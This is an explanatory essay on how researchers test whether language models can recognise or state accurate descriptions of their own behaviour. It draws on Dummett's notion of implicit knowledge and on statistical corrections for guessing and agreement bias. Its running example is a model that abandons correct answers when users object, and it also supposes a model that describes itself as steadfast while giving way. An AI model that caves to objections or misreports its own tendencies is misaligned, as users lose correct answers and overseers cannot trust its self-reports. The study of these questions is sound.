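# Recognising and producing self-descriptions: how accurately language models know their own behaviour

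## Recognising and producing a self-description: terms and scoring

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about themselves as fluently as they answer other questions. A user can ask a model whether it flatters people, whether it takes risks, or how often it makes up references. Researchers test these answers by comparing them with the model's actual behaviour. The results depend a good deal on whether the model has to describe its behaviour in its own words or only pick the right description from several. People find picking the right description easier on most subjects.

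Language models have a familiar tendency to withdraw correct answers when users object. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user replies that this doesn't sound right, and the model apologises and switches to Sydney. An observer can measure how often this happens by asking the model several hundred factual questions, objecting to each correct answer without giving a reason, and counting the withdrawals. Suppose the model withdraws 70% of its correct answers. There are at least three ways to test whether it can report this tendency.

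The first is an open question: "What do you usually do when a user objects to a correct answer?" The second is a yes/no question about a description the questioner supplies: "You usually give up a correct answer when a user objects. Is that true of you?" In the third, the model chooses one of four descriptions, for example that it usually gives up the answer, that it keeps the answer unless the user offers a reason, that it gives way only to users who claim expertise, or that it keeps the answer but softens the wording.

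A behavioural tendency is how often a model acts in a given way, or under what conditions, and it can be established only by observing the model. A self-description is a statement about the model's own tendencies, whoever wrote it, so all four options above count. A self-report is any answer the model gives to a question about itself, even just "yes" or the letter B. Production means stating a self-description in one's own words without being given candidates, as the open question requires. Recognition means picking out or accepting the accurate self-description when the questioner supplies candidates. A decoy is a false but plausible candidate.

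A model has a recognition advantage if it does better at recognition than at production and the difference remains after correcting for lucky guesses and any bias towards one answer. This also interests philosophers, because Michael Dummett described a kind of implicit knowledge that people show in practice and by readily accepting a correct formulation when someone offers it.

An open question can still tell the model which situation to describe, as "What do you do when a user objects?" does and "Tell me about your habits" does not. A model might fail the broader question only because it mentioned other habits instead of how it handles objections. A fair comparison between production and recognition therefore has to name the same situation in both, so that the production question leaves out only the behaviour.

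### Accuracy without introspection

In these experiments, introspection means arriving at a self-report through one's own internal states. A model can also produce an accurate report of its tendencies in several other ways, so accuracy alone does not show that it introspected.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, who believes on her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother. Her belief is about her own mind, but it rests on testimony, and it is wrong. The same entry recalls Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that people know themselves in much the same way they know others, except that they are always present to observe themselves. A language model can learn about itself in both ways. Its training text may contain many complaints about chatbots that cave in to users, which is a kind of testimony, and in a long conversation it can reread its own earlier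 answers. A model could use either source to say "yes, I tend to give way" without any access to whatever produces the habit.

People also confidently misreport the causes of their own choices. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shoppers choosing among identical products said they preferred one for its quality, when its position had apparently determined their choice. Wilson later limited the conclusion to unconscious sources of decisions, excluding people's access to their current conscious states. Tendencies such as giving way to objections seem more like unconscious sources of decisions than current conscious states, so the human evidence gives little reason to expect models to report them well.

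Nor does the fact that a model's behaviour follows from its own computations mean that the model can state it. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, point out that a model cannot report how probable it finds a given sentence, although that number follows directly from its weights. (They use "implicit knowledge" for everything one could compute from the model's probabilities, which is far wider than Dummett's sense.)

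Philosophers say a person has privileged access to her own mind when her knowledge of it is especially secure or comes from a method nobody else can use to learn about it. Experimenters use a weaker definition, in which a model has privileged access if it has information about itself that another model with the same outside evidence lacks. In the example, the first model has privileged access if it reports the 70% more accurately than a second model could predict it after reading the same complaints about chatbots and the same transcripts. A description is self-specific if it is true of, or predictive of, this model in particular and not AI assistants in general. An answer to the yes/no question could be accurate without being self-specific or drawing on privileged access.

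### Scores with the luck taken out

Raw percentages from different formats are not directly comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs. A model guessing at random among four options will pick the accurate description a quarter of the time, but it will hardly ever state that description by chance in an open answer.

The standard correction starts from a simple picture. On a share c of the items the model knows the answer and chooses it. On the rest it picks at random among the k options, and is right once in k times. The observed proportion correct is then p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives

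(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A model that picks the accurate description from four options 55% of the time has a score, corrected for guessing, of (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. If the same model produces the accurate description in 40% of its open answers, it has no recognition advantage, because lucky guesses account for the 15-point gap between the raw scores.

The equation holds only if markers grade the open answers strictly. "I try to take user feedback seriously" is compatible with all four options, so a marker who gives it credit raises the production score even though the answer shows no knowledge of the model's behaviour. A workable rule is to credit only answers that exclude every decoy, so that production and recognition are held to the same standard.

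The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, which corrects to 0.33, although it never knew which description was right. Whether that counts as a third of the knowledge is a matter of judgement. The model did have partial knowledge, which it could not have shown on the open question.

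A worse problem is that 1/k may be the wrong figure for a model that knows nothing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so chance is 10%. The right answers differ from the wrong ones in ways that have nothing to do with the question. This problem seems to get worse when a language model writes the wrong answers, as in MMLU-Pro. On MMLU, its four-option predecessor, Qwen3-4B reached 39%, where chance is 25%.

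Not every model exploits such cues. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But decoys for self-descriptions usually have to be invented, often by a language model, and the accurate description may stand out as the longest, the most hedged or the least flattering. Measuring a system's score from the options alone and using it in place of 1/k corrects for this. If that score were 40% for the four descriptions in the example, a score of 55% would correct to (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.25, and recognition would fall below production instead of appearing to tie with it.

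### Saying yes to everything

Yes/no questions can overstate a model's self-knowledge if they include only true descriptions of it. A model that accepts 90% of those might also accept 80% of false ones.

Agreement bias is the tendency to accept descriptions whether or not they are true. Survey researchers call it acquiescence and have studied it in people for decades. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the human effect. The bias is a particular problem in the objection example, because a model that gives way to users might say yes to "You give way to users" for exactly that reason. Its answer would be correct but would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Giving the model the opposite description, "You hold your ground when users object", would expose the bias if the model accepted that too.

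Signal detection theory, a body of statistics that psychologists use for perception and memory, separates the ability to tell true from false from the readiness to say yes. It needs two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of true descriptions the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false ones it accepts. The theory supposes that each description produces some degree of apparent fit, that these values scatter along a bell curve, and that the curve for true descriptions sits a certain distance to the right of the curve for false ones. The model says yes whenever the fit exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off raises both H and F but leaves the distance between the curves alone. That distance, in standard deviations, is

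d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. For hits of 90% and false alarms of 80%, z gives 1.28 and 0.84, so d′ = 0.44. Zero would mean no ability to tell the two apart.

d′ also predicts how well the model would do in a forced choice between one true and one false description. The cut-off doesn't matter here, because the model only has to pick whichever fits better. The difference between two such values has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected proportion correct is the area under the bell curve below d′/√2. Here d′/√2 is 0.31, which gives about 62%. This model, which accepts 90% of true descriptions, would be correct 12 percentage points more often than chance.

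Models do not always lean towards "yes". Braun gave five models some 3,400 English questions about legal texts, about as many Polish ones and a smaller German set, first as a choice between two options and then in several yes/no wordings. In English, all five models said "no" more often than their choices between options implied. GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times in the neutral wording but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times when it stood alone in a yes/no question. Braun reads this as a bias towards the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but his counts don't quite support that. When the question was "Do you disagree...?", a "no" meant siding with the first option, so a bias towards "no" should have raised GPT-4o's count above 2,129. Instead it fell to 1,476, and the other four models' counts also fell. That looks more like reluctance to endorse whatever statement the question contains,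 or perhaps the neutral format drew models towards the option listed first. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

To correct for a model's lean in self-descriptions, researchers have to measure it with the model and wording they are using, rather than borrow a correction factor from another experiment. Even a setting like reasoning effort can shift the lean. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that more reasoning made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but reduced the lean in Google's Gemini 3 models.

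### Recognition beats recall on ordinary facts

The same applies to questions on other subjects. Teachers have long known that multiple-choice tests overstate what students know. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, repeat the standard warning that people can recognise an answer they could not reproduce, or can guess it. Multiple-choice tests overstate what chatbots know in the same way.

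*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared recognising an answer with producing one, using questions about the news. It tested six commercial chatbots, with web search switched on, on questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Each question from one day was asked twice, once with five options and once without, and three other language models graded the open answers against the correct one. Over 850 paired items, the chatbots scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on the grader. All three graders agreed on nearly 95% of the items, so loose marking is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Correcting for guessing among five options lowers the 86.9% to 83.6%, which leaves a gap of about thirteen points.

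Search may explain some of that gap. A list of candidate answers gives a chatbot something specific to look up, and Suzgun and colleagues traced most errors to failures in finding the right source. The gap also varied between systems, from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for the older and weaker GPT-4o mini. Still, if chatbots pick out the host city of a peace conference more reliably than they name it, they could be expected to do the same with their own habits. A recognition advantage for self-descriptions could be the same advantage found with any other fact.

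Davidson and colleagues could examine the source of the ordinary advantage more closely because they controlled what their models had read. They invented 150 facts about made-up entities, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of each fact. At intervals they tested whether the models could state the answer, accept the true answer, and reject a false one. The models could judge candidate answers before they could state the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the answer collapsed quickly, while their ability to judge answers declined more slowly. For a time, then, a model can reliably confirm a fact that it can't yet state or can no longer state.

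Their tests of existing commercial models included NBA game scores from around 2013. GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort stated the right score 50% of the time, and it accepted 80% of the true scores and 12% of the false ones. That gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.17, or about 2.0, and a predicted 92% in a forced choice, which corrects for guessing to about 85%. This prediction depends on the bell-curve assumption. If instead the model has no information beyond its yes or no, and guesses at random whenever it accepts both scores or rejects both, the predicted forced-choice score is 84%, or 68% after correction. Recognition is well above recall under either assumption, but the size of the gap depends on which one is right. That can't be determined from the yes/no answers alone, so measuring how a model does in a forced choice requires running one.

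The choice of decoys matters as much as the choice of formula. Davidson and colleagues remark that a claim naming Banana as France's capital is far easier to reject than one naming London. Similarly, using decoy self-descriptions such as "I reply to objections in Latin" would push a model's recognition score close to perfect without showing that the model knows its own behaviour.

Refusals can also distort the comparison by lowering scores on open questions. The smallest GPT 5.4 model declined to answer most open questions on obscure facts, probably because its developers had trained it to, but it answered yes/no questions about the same facts. A model trained to say little about itself could show a similar gap between formats, and the gap would reflect that training more than what the model knows.

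*The Future of Facts* also reports that a model trained on a changed version of a fact began to state the new answer and almost stopped stating the old one, but accepted both when asked to judge them. The training text never said that the old answer had become false. A model retrained to hold its ground against objections might likewise accept both the old and new descriptions of its behaviour, and a questioner who offered only the new one would see a perfect result. Whether self-descriptions behave like facts about invented diseases is an open question, especially since Davidson and colleagues' models had read each fact stated explicitly, whereas a model may never have read a sentence stating its own tendency.

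### Do models judge better than they generate?

The evidence has been mixed when models are tested on subjects other than themselves, and much of the disagreement is due to which candidates the experimenters included.

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen models answer each question several times, on tasks covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. They then compared the answer each model picked as its best with one chosen at random. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's pick was not significantly better than the random answer. Picking raised LLaMA-3 70B's score from 77.7% to 78.8% on school mathematics and lowered LLaMA-2 7B's from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. The test was hard because all the candidates were answers the model was likely to produce, and if none of them was right, the model could not pick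 a right one.

*Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can write what a text from a particular decade between 1831 and 1930 might plausibly have contained. Its developers also showed models their own low-scoring answers, each alongside the genuine historical text. Every reasoning model tested (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers) could tell the two apart, with accuracies between 71% and 84%, or between 42% and 68% when corrected for guessing between two options. Style may have helped, since genuine Victorian prose and a chatbot's imitation of it differ in more than content. The result nonetheless runs against West and colleagues (2024), who concluded that models learn to generate more readily than to understand. *Chronologic* suggests that either historical pastiche is unusually easy to criticise or reasoning models have changed the balance,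 but its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other evidence favours judging answers over producing them. In *UQ* (2025), a project on unanswered questions, models' ability to check candidate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. The trend became noisier when the researchers added two more models, and the better answerer was not always the better checker. Chandak and colleagues found that the format of the judging also matters. On hard mathematics problems, models were significantly more accurate when choosing from a list than under any other scoring method, including one in which they judged each option separately. Yes/no and multiple-choice recognition are therefore not interchangeable, even though both show the model the answer.

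*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can recognise right answers without being able to produce them. The theorem applies when answers are scored by how far training has raised or lowered their probability relative to the starting model. Such a score can rank right answers above wrong ones even if the probability of right answers grows by no more than a constant factor. For example, a correct answer that started at one in a billion can rise to two in a billion and rank first, but the model will practically never write it. Only experiments can establish how often this happens with self-descriptions.

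### Portraits that fit everyone

Even after scores are corrected for guessing and agreement, a model can still score well without self-specific knowledge. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported an experiment in which he gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same text, presented to each as an individual portrait. The text was made up of statements that apply to nearly anybody, such as that the reader tends to be self-critical. On average, the students rated its accuracy above four out of five.

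It is easy to write descriptions of this kind for models. "I try to be helpful, I sometimes make mistakes, and I add caveats when I am unsure" would fit almost every AI assistant. A model that accepts this description is right, so the answer counts as a hit and raises d′. Even in the forced choice, a model that knows only what assistants are generally like can score well if the decoys describe odd behaviour that no assistant shows. General knowledge may also be enough to answer the objection example correctly, because giving way to users is a widely reported fault of chatbots.

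The questioner can choose decoys that are true of other assistants but false of the one being tested, so that general knowledge no longer favours the accurate description. Alternatively, the questioner can ask the same question about AI assistants in general, which is called the generic control, and see whether the answers differ.

Recognising a true description of oneself is also different from recognising one's own writing, on which results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier findings: Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to tell one's own text from that of others, Davidson and colleagues found in 2024 that models just picked the answer they thought best, and Laine and colleagues found above-chance results for only some models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the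 ten had written a passage, and the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, no better than chance. In the yes/no version, a model that always denied authorship would have scored 90%, and most of the ten did worse than that. Yet *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models predict the next word more confidently when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, even when all of them are playing a pirate. Models may therefore recognise their own text to some degree internally without showing it in their answers. These results don't settle whether a model can recognise a true description of its habits, since a person can know that she interrupts people and still fail to pick out her own sentences from a transcript.

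## Dummett's implicit knowledge

A fluent speaker of English can understand a sentence that nobody has uttered before, but she usually can't explain how the meanings of its words combine into the meaning of the whole. Philosophers call a full statement of the principles that govern this a meaning-theory, and they have not completed one for any natural language. Michael Dummett (1925–2011), an Oxford philosopher of language and logic, asked in what sense a speaker could be said to know such a theory when she uses her language correctly but can't state any of it.

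Dummett gave his answer in a 1978 lecture, "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?", later collected in *The Seas of Language* (1993). A journal has since reprinted a slightly different Spanish version, also from 1978 (Dummett 2017, *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje*). On his definition, a person knows a principle implicitly if her knowledge shows partly in what she does and partly in her readiness to recognise a statement of the principle as correct when someone offers it, even if she could not state it herself.

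Dummett's example is chess. In practice everyone who learns the game hears some of the rules, but he sees no reason why a person couldn't learn it without hearing any, as long as someone corrected each illegal move. If someone then suggested that only the knight may jump over other pieces, she would agree, perhaps after a moment's thought. Dummett finds it unthinkable that she could learn to obey the rules and still be unable to recognise them. He says the rules guide her, and that she doesn't merely happen to conform to them.

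The chess player looks a lot like a model with a recognition advantage. The model that withdraws 70% of its correct answers when users object would seem to meet both halves of the definition if it couldn't describe this habit when asked an open question but reliably picked the right description from four. However, Dummett was writing about people and did not apply his definition to models' self-descriptions.

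His definition also applies to one principle at a time, whereas a recognition advantage is an average over many. Suppose that, after correcting for lucky guesses, a model can state 40 of its 100 tendencies and recognise 60. Then it can recognise at least 20 that it can't state, and more if it fails to recognise some that it can state. To find out which tendencies are candidates for implicit knowledge, we would have to compare the model's two answers for each one.

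### Between reciting a rule and merely obeying it

Dummett places implicit knowledge in the middle of a scale. At one end, an inexperienced cook has memorised a recipe and repeats each instruction to herself as she carries it out. Her knowledge is explicit, which for Dummett means she can produce it on request. At the other end, a swimmer can't say what she does with her arms and legs, even when she reflects or watches herself closely. To say that she "knows how" to swim means only that she can swim because she has learned to.

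Dummett denies that speaking a language is an ability like swimming. He recalls a P. G. Wodehouse character who, when asked whether he can speak Spanish, replies that he doesn't know because he has never tried. That reply would be less absurd if the question were about swimming. A person who falls into water for the first time might make the right movements, perhaps without even knowing that she is swimming. But someone who has never learned Norwegian can't even try to speak it, because she doesn't know what speaking Norwegian consists in.

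Giving way to objections is more like swimming in this respect. A model can do it without having any idea that it does, and that would not be magical.

Dummett also distinguishes implicit knowledge from the unconscious knowledge that the linguist Noam Chomsky ascribes to speakers. English speakers understand that "she" can refer to Mary in "Mary said she was tired", but not in "She said Mary was tired". Chomsky explains this by rules that speakers have never put into words. His explanation doesn't require that speakers would agree with the rules if they saw them, whereas Dummett's account does. Dummett thinks a regularity that speakers could not recognise even on reflection is a matter for psychologists and is not part of what their words mean.

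### Dummett's reasons, and Tsai's objection

The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai, in *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge*, divides Dummett's case into arguments from rationality, from dilemma and from communicability.

The argument from rationality starts from the fact that people speak on purpose. In a passage quoted in Tsai's *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?*, Dummett writes that "intention or motive in performing an action is always based upon knowledge". A bare ability isn't enough, because people can do things without knowing how they do them. Someone who chooses a sentence to make a promise must know what the sentence means.

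The dilemma arises if a speaker knows the meaning-theory of English explicitly, because she would then have to know it in some language. If that language were English, the theory would explain her understanding of English by assuming it. If it were another language, her understanding of that language would also need explaining. Dummett adds that if speakers had explicit knowledge of the theory, philosophers could learn the theory by asking them.

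The argument from communicability seems to be aimed at hidden knowledge. Dummett takes its main premise from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that people can convey their thoughts to one another exactly. If understanding consisted of inner processes, a listener could only guess that the speaker's words meant the same to both of them. If the guess could never be confirmed, nobody could be certain of having communicated anything. If the listener could confirm it by asking for an explanation or seeing how the speaker used the words elsewhere, the use of the words would settle the matter and the guess about inner processes would be unnecessary. As Weiss (2002) explains in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, Dummett therefore requires anyone who ascribes knowledge to speakers to say how those speakers manifest it.

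Most of this does not apply to a model's tendencies. The dilemma disappears because the model already knows English, so there is nothing circular about its knowing explicitly, in English, that it gives in to users. The argument from rationality would apply only if the model gave in on purpose, guided by some principle about doing so. Weiss's point about manifestation does apply, but it establishes only that a claim of implicit knowledge needs evidence. Dummett could argue that speakers must have implicit knowledge because nothing else would explain rational speech. There is no such argument for a model's habits, so implicit knowledge would have to be demonstrated for each tendency.

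Tsai doubts that the case succeeds even for speakers. To guide them, the meaning-theory has to work as a rule that they follow, and Tsai argues that Dummett's account of how it does so confuses knowing a meaning-theory with knowing a set of grammars. With some schooling, people can learn the grammar of their language and state it when prompted. But a meaning-theory is a technical system of axioms that is supposed to yield the meaning of every possible sentence, and it is hard to see why an ordinary speaker would assent to one of the axioms. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, defends the view that speakers have implicit knowledge of meaning, but concedes that they may not recognise an apt formulation of what they know.

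This objection is weaker against self-descriptions. "You usually give up a correct answer when a user objects" is in plain words, like a rule of chess. We could expect a model that knew this about itself to recognise the sentence, but it might not recognise a description of the calculations behind the habit.

Dummett also worried about what Tsai calls the delivery problem. Knowledge explains an ability only if it supplies the right information when the speaker needs it, and Dummett admitted that "we have no account of the deliveries of such implicit knowledge". Tsai thinks he could not have given one. Dummett treats the meaning-theory as a way of representing what speakers can do, and in one place writes of "feigning to attribute" knowledge of it to them. Representing their abilities this way may make their speech intelligible to a theorist, but it doesn't explain how the knowledge produces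 a judgement.

Tsai, following the American philosopher Donald Davidson, advises dropping the problem. When Mrs Malaprop, a character in a comedy by Sheridan, speaks of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", listeners understand her to mean a nice arrangement of epithets, although no theory of English gives her words that meaning. Knowing such a theory is therefore not enough to understand her, and listeners don't need to share it with her beforehand. Davidson holds that people speak in accord with a theory that only those who describe their speech need. Similarly, a description of a model's tendencies could fit its behaviour even if only the researcher knew the description.

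### Tacit knowledge, which nobody has to acknowledge

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a rival notion, tacit knowledge, that does not depend on what speakers would accept. As Waights Hickman summarises, Evans proposed that each axiom of a meaning-theory corresponds to a disposition in the speaker, and that these dispositions help to explain how she acquires, loses and revises her understanding. If a person learns one new word and can then understand any number of sentences containing it, a single state probably explains her understanding of them all. Davies identified tacit knowledge with the structure underlying the dispositions, provided that the structure's parts correspond to the steps in the theory's derivations.

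Evans did not regard tacit knowledge as genuine belief, because it serves only one purpose. Somebody who believes that she gives in under pressure can act on that belief in many ways, such as taking a friend along to a negotiation, avoiding salesmen, or warning her colleagues. A state that merely makes her give in doesn't lead her to do any of these things. Waights Hickman accepts Evans's criterion and argues that knowledge of meaning satisfies it. On her account, implicit knowledge, like explicit knowledge, can serve as a reason for many different actions, although the person who has it can't put it into words.

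The criterion suggests a further test, which is whether a model that accepts a true description of itself also acts on it. If the model knows that it changes its answers when users object, it might advise a user not to check its answers by objecting to them, or choose a procedure that doesn't depend on its keeping to an answer. If accepting the description makes no difference to anything else the model does, its acceptance could be little more than a trained reply.

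Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) makes the most direct case for ascribing tacit knowledge to language models, using Davies's account rather than Dummett's. Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, which is easily true of a language model because both are text. Second, inputs with related meanings must pass through a common mechanism, so that one component is responsible for every answer that depends on the location of the Eiffel Tower, for example. Third, those inputs must share some feature that sends them to that mechanism.

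Davies believed that neural networks of the relevant kind fail the last condition because they represent a word by a pattern of activity that varies with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", and the two need not have any part in common. Budding proposes a weaker condition. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which Budding argues is enough to route related inputs through the same mechanism.

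The evidence for a common mechanism comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. They then overwrote one association stored in those parts of the model, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. The model mostly gave the new answer to reworded questions as well, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

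Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to rewordings or changed other facts too, and Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. Their result casts more doubt on where the fact is stored than on whether a common mechanism exists. But Budding also uses the editing experiments to support the weaker version of Davies's condition, so much of her case depends on one line of research with one old model. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

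Even if Budding is right, researchers could not tell from a model's tacit knowledge whether to trust its self-reports. Suppose a single mechanism makes a model back down on geography, arithmetic and history. The model would then have something like tacit knowledge of the rule "withdraw the answer when the user objects", but it could still deny following it. Another model might back down through several unrelated mechanisms and still describe the habit accurately, because its training data included complaints about chatbots. Dummett's definition is more useful here because it includes what the model accepts.

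### What a model has to reject

Dummett requires the speaker to recognise the formulation as correct, not just agree with it. If the self-taught chess player agreed that only the knight may jump, and then agreed just as readily that only the bishop may jump, nobody would say she knew the rule.

The same check works for the model that gives in to objections. The true description is "You usually give up a correct answer when a user objects", and a suitable false one is "You keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it". The questioner offers each separately.

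| | Rejects the false description | Accepts the false description |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the true description** | Tells them apart, as Dummett's definition requires | Agrees with both, as agreement bias would make it do |
| **Rejects the true description** | Endorses neither, perhaps from caution or training | Tells them apart but has its own behaviour the wrong way round |

Only the top left cell counts towards implicit knowledge. A single pair is weak evidence, because a model that answers at random, with yes and no equally likely, will produce that result a quarter of the time. With many pairs, the questioner can subtract the share in the bottom right cell from the share in the top left. This leaves out pairs in which the model accepts or rejects both descriptions, and the difference always equals H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

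A model that consistently falls in the bottom right cell is not just guessing. Its developers might have trained it to describe itself as steadfast without making it steadfast. The model would then be wrong about itself, although its answers would reveal something about its training, and a questioner who knew that they were the reverse of its behaviour could even use them to predict that behaviour.

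Dummett deliberately includes willingness in his definition, which requires the speaker to be both able and prepared to recognise the formulation. A model that refuses to endorse any description of itself fails on willingness, and its refusals are little evidence about its ability. Asking it to choose between the two descriptions may then show that it can tell them apart, even if its answers to yes/no questions do not.

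Several descriptions can fit the same behaviour, so the researcher also has to check which one is true. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its correct answers might fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they might fit a rule about pupil shape equally well. Only an unusual animal, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, would show which rule the network uses. Similarly, a model that withdraws 70% of its answers might be responding to disagreement or merely to an unfriendly tone. The researcher has to try polite objections and rude agreement before deciding which description is true. Otherwise, a model could be marked wrong for rejecting a false description.

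### A habit is not evidence of knowing about it

The chess player's legal moves are evidence that she knows the rules. When the model gives in to a user, its behaviour is evidence that the description is true, but not that the model knows it. Similarly, a man's snoring does not show that he knows he snores. This is the main weakness in the analogy, because half of Dummett's definition is that the knowledge shows in practice.

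Dummett distinguishes the regularities that a speaker makes use of from those she may be unaware of and that a psychologist could help her discover. He counts only the first kind as part of her language. He compares the philosopher to someone watching an unfamiliar game who wants to learn what the players need to know in order to play, not to find hidden patterns in their moves. Most of the tendencies that researchers would like models to report, such as flattery or giving way, look like hidden patterns, because nobody needs to know about them to take part in a conversation.

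The two cases also differ in how a description is tested. For Dummett, the only conclusive test of a meaning-theory is that speakers, on reflection, recognise it as correct, and a good fit with their observed behaviour isn't enough. For a model's tendencies, the test is observed behaviour. If the model denies that it gives way and the transcripts show it doing so 70% of the time, the model is wrong. It also breaks no rule in the remaining 30%, whereas a chess player who moves a rook diagonally has made a mistake.

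Some behaviour may come closer to the chess case. A model might keep its answer because it has learned a principle about when to change an answer and applies it to each objection. Waights Hickman quotes the philosopher John Hyman, who says that nobody can be guided by a fact she doesn't know, just as a traveller can't follow a guide he can't see. If a principle guides the model in this way, changing what the model knows about it should change the behaviour. Researchers could persuade or train the model to believe that it keeps its answers when challenged, then count how often it changes them. If the rate stayed at 70%, the belief was probably not guiding the behaviour. A lower rate would suggest that such beliefs can influence the behaviour, though not that the original belief had been doing so.

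Without such evidence, a model's ability to tell true descriptions from false ones shows only that it meets the recognition half of Dummett's definition. The answers don't support calling this implicit knowledge in his full sense.

The practical half of Dummett's definition also separates implicit knowledge from half-forgotten facts. Davidson and colleagues' models could confirm invented facts that they could no longer state. But the models could use those facts only to answer questions about them, so the knowledge could not show in any practice and would not meet Dummett's definition.

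### Remembering or working it out

A model might also accept a description because of an inference it makes only when it sees the description. Suppose someone tells an English speaker that adjectives of size come before adjectives of colour. She tries "a big red bus" and "a red big bus", finds that the second sounds odd, and agrees. She has used an ability she already had, but it's less clear that she already knew the rule. A sceptic could say that she discovered it from these two examples.

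Dummett allows the speaker time to reflect and requires only that she need no further observation. Consulting her own sense of the language would presumably count for him as reflection, even if the general statement is new to her. He doesn't say how much working out she may do before her answer stops being recognition. If there were no limit, a person would implicitly know everything she could eventually derive from what she knows, and the term "implicit knowledge" would lose most of its usefulness.

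Reasoning models can write at length before they answer. One of them might imagine a user objecting, write its own reply, see that the reply gives way, and accept the description. The model would then have produced and read a new sample of its behaviour, which looks like the further observation that Dummett excludes. A second model that read the same imaginary exchange could draw the same conclusion, so the reading gives the first model no privileged access. The first model may still have an advantage in writing the sample, if its imagined replies resemble its real ones more closely than another model's guesses would.

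Such trials could also produce a recognition advantage without any dormant knowledge. Given four descriptions of what happens when a user objects, the model can see which differences to look for and try out a case for each. An open question about the same situation gives it less to test. If the model does much better on the open question when first asked to imagine several cases, it probably struggled before because it didn't know what to try.

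A questioner can forbid written reasoning and ask for an immediate yes or no. This stops the model from experimenting in writing, but it still does a great deal of computation before the first word of its answer, and may work out there what it would do. The answer alone doesn't show whether the description matched something already stored or something the model had just worked out. It can help to ask about tendencies that are hard to imagine in a short trial, such as a habit that appears only after fifty exchanges. If the model recognises such a habit as readily as it recognises giving way to a single objection, a quick rehearsal is a less likely explanation, although the model may still have read about the habit in descriptions of other chatbots.

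## Classification rules: choosing the rule and stating it

Sorting texts by a rule resembles playing chess more than giving way to users does, because a model can break the rules in both sorting and chess. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had language models sort texts by a rule and then report the rule in two formats. They did most of the work by June 2023, using four sizes of GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-4, then a few months old. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design still compares recognition with production unusually directly.

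### One rule, three tasks

The ArticulateRules dataset contains 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word W" or "starts with the word W", where W changes from problem to problem. Each text is a short string of unrelated words, usually five. A text is labelled True if it fits the rule and False if it doesn't.

In one problem, the rule is that the text repeats the word "connect". The prompt describes the pattern as simple and expressible in plain English, then lists several dozen labelled texts. "Connect connect matter could" is labelled True. "Connect made learn walk yard" is labelled False, because the word appears only once. In the sorting task, the model labels a new text. In the multiple-choice task, it chooses between two descriptions, that the text repeats "connect" or that it contains "connect" or "company". The second description can't be right, because the text labelled False also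 contains "connect". In the free task, the model has to state the pattern itself.

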